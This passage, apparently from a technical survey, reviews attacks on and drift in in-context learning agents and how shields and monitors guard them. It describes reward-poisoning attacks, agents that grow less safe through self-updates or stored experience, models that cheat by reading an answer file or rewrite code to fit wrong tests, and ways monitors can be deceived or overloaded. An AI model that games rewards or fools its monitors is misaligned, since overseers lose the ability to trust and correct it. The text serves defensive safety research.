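The more the opponent can do, the more the shield must restrict the agent. Suppose a car follows another at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs 25 metres to stop. Ignoring reaction time, it needs almost no gap if the car in front can brake no harder than it can. If the car in front can brake at 10 metres per second squared, it stops within 20 metres, and the gap must be at least 5 metres. If the car in front might hit a wreck and stop dead, the gap must be 25 metres. If D includes vehicles that can appear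 anywhere on the road without warning, no gap is enough, and the shield won't let the car drive at all.

Designers can narrow D to ordinary behaviour, and Bajcsy and Fisac suggest using large generative models to predict what people might do in a given situation. They note that rigidly pessimistic assumptions have often made automated systems overcautious even in normal interactions. But a shield with fixed worst-case assumptions is harder to steer, because it doesn't estimate how likely each move is. An hour of gentle driving by the car in front does not shorten the gap it keeps. A shield that learned its bounds from that hour would keep a shorter gap, which could be too short when the car in front braked hard.

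### Poisoned rewards

The main experiments on deliberate steering of in-context reinforcement learners are by Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*. They knew of no earlier work on reward poisoning for agents that learn how to learn. In their threat model, the attacker alters only the rewards that the agent observes. At each step, the agent observes

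r̃ = r† with probability ε, and r̃ = r otherwise,

where r is the true reward and r† is the attacker's version. The agent isn't told which rewards are false. The attacker tries to minimise the agent's total true reward and incurs a penalty if its changes exceed a size limit. In the main experiments ε is 0.4.

Suppose a learner chooses between two bandit arms by their observed average rewards. Arm A's true average is 0.8 and arm B's is 0.5. If A's reward appears lower by 1 on 40% of its pulls, its observed average falls to 0.4, and the learner comes to prefer B. But the false rewards cluster around −0.2, which gives the learner a reason to discount them if it learned in pretraining that every arm averages between 0 and 1. Sasnauskas and colleagues think their method benefits from this kind of prior knowledge.

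The researchers built AT-DPT by taking a decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) and adding a second training phase on 200 tasks, each with its own attacker. In every round, the agent acted while the attackers falsified its rewards. The attackers then learned from the true rewards how to do more damage, and the agent learned to predict the action that was actually best from the falsified record. The agent's weights stayed frozen after this phase.

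The first test used bandits with five arms and 500 pulls. The table gives the regret, the total reward lost by not always pulling the best arm. Choosing arms at random would give a regret of about 167.

| Learner | Attack trained against this learner | Random attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT | 24.2 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| DPT | 59.4 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 94.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |
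| Robust Thompson sampling | 92.5 | 33.9 | 10.2 |
| UCB | 88.1 | 38.1 | 16.0 |
| UCB with extreme rewards removed | 82.5 | 31.8 | 15.8 |

(AT-DPT faced attackers from a different training run, so it had not met these particular ones before.)

Adversarial training cut regret under attack by more than half. On clean data, the adversarially trained model (AT-DPT) had 13% higher regret than the ordinary DPT and about 50% higher regret than Thompson sampling. Under random attacks, AT-DPT did slightly worse than every other learner, so its robustness is partly specific to the kind of corruption it trained on.

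An attacker that adapts to the agent's past behaviour made this plainer. Against it, a version of AT-DPT trained only on fixed attacks had a regret of 88, about the same as Thompson sampling. Training against adaptive attackers reduced this to 37 but raised the regret on clean data to 21, compared with 12 for the ordinary DPT. (The clean figure of 21 varied widely between runs.)

Results were similar in the other tasks. In bandits whose ten arms share a hidden structure, regret under attack was 2.5 for AT-DPT, 71 for DPT and 35 for an algorithm designed to resist corruption. In a small grid world with two goals, one worth twice as much as the other, AT-DPT earned 242 under attack and DPT earned 144. Without an attack, AT-DPT earned 267 and DPT earned 307, so robustness reduced the reward by 13%. In a task with a 3D room and camera images, AT-DPT earned 105 under attack and 113 without, while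 PPO, which updates its weights, earned 84 under attack and 124 without.

The method needs someone to supply the best action for each training task. When the researchers replaced 30% of these actions in the bandit tasks with the second-best arm, regret under attack rose from 24 to 41. The method also has no proof that training reaches the intended balance between the agent and the attackers. No learner can detect a false record that looks exactly like a genuine record from another task.

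None of these tasks has safety costs, so the experiments measure lost reward rather than harm. With a model-based shield, making the learner robust mainly improves performance. For an agent like SCARED, which learns about hazards from recorded costs, robustness would matter for safety too, because a falsified cost can make a hazard look harmless. Nobody seems to have tested adversarial training on corrupted costs.

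### Steering that nobody intends

An agent can also steer its own learning if its actions change the environment that supplies its feedback. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies policies that change the rewards and transitions they learn from, as when a recommendation system changes what its users like. The standard solution concept is a performatively stable policy, which remains optimal in the environment it creates.

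A stable policy can still be harmful. Suppose a share x of an audience likes provocative posts and the rest like calm ones, so a provocative post earns a reward of x and a calm one earns 1 − x. At first x is 0.4, so calm posts earn more, but each post moves x by 0.02 towards the style of that post. If the agent explores with six provocative posts in a row, x reaches 0.52 and provocative posts now earn more. Always posting calm content and always posting provocative content are both stable policies, and the reward per post approaches 1 under either, so the reward does not favour the calmer audience.

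Language models drift in a similar way when they revise posts to increase engagement. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this in-context reward hacking, in which repeated attempts make the agent more helpful by the measure it is pursuing but less safe than it was at the first attempt. In the paper's test, toxicity rose over successive versions in 76% of runs with GPT-4 and 85% with Llama-3.1-405B, compared with about 50% expected if there were no trend. Both models are older, and the engagement scores came from another language model rather than a real audience.

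The most recent evidence comes from *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents that rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or tools between tasks while their weights stay frozen. Each agent did ordinary work as a personal assistant, with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. After each attempt, the agent received feedback on whether it had completed the task, but none on safety. It could then update its files and try again, with at most three attempts per task. The researchers later switched off the updates and tested the agent on new tasks that it could complete safely. They gave the same tests to a copy that had never updated itself.

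In one example, the agent adopted a general rule after feedback on a task where the rule was useful. On a later task, the rule led it to disclose access information that the recipient didn't need, while a copy of the agent without the updates kept the information private. Das and colleagues tested Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The updates raised task completion in all but one combination of model and update type, and caused safety failures in every combination.

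The comparison shows that ordinary feedback can lead to unsafe behaviour later, but its failure rates do not show how common such failures are in normal use. The researchers kept only safety tests that the agent passed without updates, then revised the tasks to find failures in the updated agent. A language model also judged the outcomes.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this selection by using existing safety tests. The agents stored experience only from harmless tasks, then retrieved up to three entries for each new task. The table gives the share of harmful web tasks the agents carried out. In the control, longer instructions replaced the stored experience to keep the prompt the same length.

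| Model | Without experience | With harmless experience | Control of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the experience caused most of the increase. Every stored entry describes how to carry out a task and none describes refusing one, which biases the agents towards acting. Retrieving more entries made GPT-4o even less safe. Adding records of refusals reduced the harm, but the agents also refused harmless requests more often.

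Memory can unintentionally steer an agent toward poor choices that the rules still permit. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored user traits such as impatience or an interest in saving money in agents' memory. In scenarios where these traits should not have mattered, the agents chose worse settings for their tool calls in 38% to 83% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral memories. A guardrail that checks only whether a call is allowed would miss a permitted call with a poor setting.

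The environment may also contain a loophole that the agent finds by exploring. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had language models play ten word games in a row with a full record of the earlier games. A file elsewhere in the environment contained the answer. Three models sometimes read it, often only after several games, and a model that had read it once almost always did so again. The record may have encouraged the repetition, but the models in those runs may also have been more inclined to cheat from the start. Deleting the first reading of the file from some records would help separate these explanations.

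Experience can improve safety if the feedback covers safety. In *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026), a household agent based on a small vision-language model stored verified lessons about hazards. It completed 17.8% of test runs safely without memory and 42.2% after 60 training episodes. The agent learned about hazards because its feedback covered them, unlike the feedback given to the personal assistants.

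### Sensors and rules outside the context

The most direct way to keep a monitor from being deceived is to give it measurements that do not pass through the agent's context. The cart's monitor can read the distance sensor itself, and a separate meter can record costs. In the airline experiment, the guardrails checked the database instead of relying on what the customer had told the agent. Bajcsy and Fisac add that unauthorised parties must not be able to remove or alter the safety mechanism.

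Two sensors with separate wiring can still make errors at the same time. Suppose each sensor overstates the distance in 1% of checks, and the monitor uses the shorter reading, so it overstates the distance only when both sensors do. If the errors are independent, this happens in only 0.01% of checks. If half of each sensor's errors come from a shared cause, such as glare, it happens in at least 0.5%, fifty times as often. Adding a different type of sensor may therefore help more than adding a second copy. Adaptive shields need particular care because their bounds depend on measurement errors being random. An environment that biases every friction reading upwards would make the shield more permissive with each batch.

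Rules also work better when a program outside the context enforces them. In Roth and colleagues' experiments, prompts that explicitly forbade cheating reduced it for all five models tested but did not eliminate it. The models could cheat by reading the answer file or exploiting a planted bug in the game, so blocking the file and fixing the bug would have prevented both. When agents exploit gaps in an environment, *AI Finds A Way* (2026) likewise recommends enforcing constraints that designers had left implicit.

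Wan and colleagues had the agent's own model list three to five safety constraints for each task, then generate several possible actions and combine the better ones. GPT-4o ranked the results, and the system stopped if every option broke a constraint. In simulated tool-use tasks, the rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 22–33%, depending on the model, to 4–7%, while helpfulness hardly changed. GPT-4 judged the final safety, so some of the gain could reflect agreement between two related judges. The method can reduce harms that people haven't specified, but only if a model can identify them in advance.

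### Removing false lessons

Robust learning rules and memory checks both address the agent's proposals. *GLOVE* (2026) describes a system that compares stored experience with fresh evidence and removes or revises entries that the evidence contradicts. This works well for outdated facts, but if the fresh evidence comes from the same corrupted source as the stored entries, it will confirm the false ones.

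*DriftGuard* (2026) tests whether memory caused a change in a language-model agent's actions. It replays decisions in pairs offline to train a detector, which then adds about as much overhead as a light guardrail. The operator of a small in-context learner could make a similar comparison by running the frozen network with and without the suspicious entries in its record. A large difference shows that those entries affect the agent's actions, but a healthy agent's behaviour also depends on its record, so the operator still has to decide whether the lesson is a bad one.

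*COBALT* (2026) gave language models incorrect test cases for programming problems and found that even recent models often changed their programs to fit these tests. Adding examples with corrupted feedback to the training data reduced this behaviour but did not remove it.

### Counting interventions

A limit on the total number of interventions can stop an agent that keeps proposing unsafe actions. Once the agent reaches the limit, the fallback policy keeps control until a person has reviewed the case. The shield must not switch off at the limit, because the agent could then carry out its next unsafe proposal. The limit helps most when the monitor makes mistakes, since each further unsafe proposal is another one the monitor could miss. With a perfect monitor and a reliable fallback, the limit adds no safety.

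No study described here tests such a limit, and setting it is difficult. In the two-armed bandit with executed actions in the log, the shield intervened on about 40% of steps, so a limit of 20 interventions would be reached after about 50 steps. A hostile environment could also deliberately trigger enough interventions to reach the limit and halt the system. The fallback must therefore be able to wait safely for as long as the review takes.

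A rise in the rate of interventions can give an earlier warning. If the shield normally intervenes on 2% of steps, independently each time, the chance of eight or more interventions in 100 steps is about one in a thousand. Real interventions tend to cluster because one bad plan can cause several, so a practical threshold should be higher. A high rate also isn't enough to identify the cause. The cart's interventions rose from zero to three when the agent switched from a cautious policy to a faster one, without any interference from the environment.

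Slow steering is harder to detect. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes drift that develops over hundreds or thousands of interactions without an anomaly at any single step. If the intervention rate rises from 2% to 3%, the difference takes about 1,800 steps to exceed three standard errors. The baseline should come from an early period that the operator has checked, since a rolling average would rise with the drift.

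The intervention rate mainly detects steered proposals, which a correct shield already blocks. A monitor with a false distance reading may not intervene at all, and it never intervenes against a harm outside its specification. A sudden drop in the rate therefore also deserves attention. The operator can run the frozen policy on the logged contexts to see whether the agent still proposes the actions the shield used to reject. If it does, the monitor's measurements or rules have probably changed.
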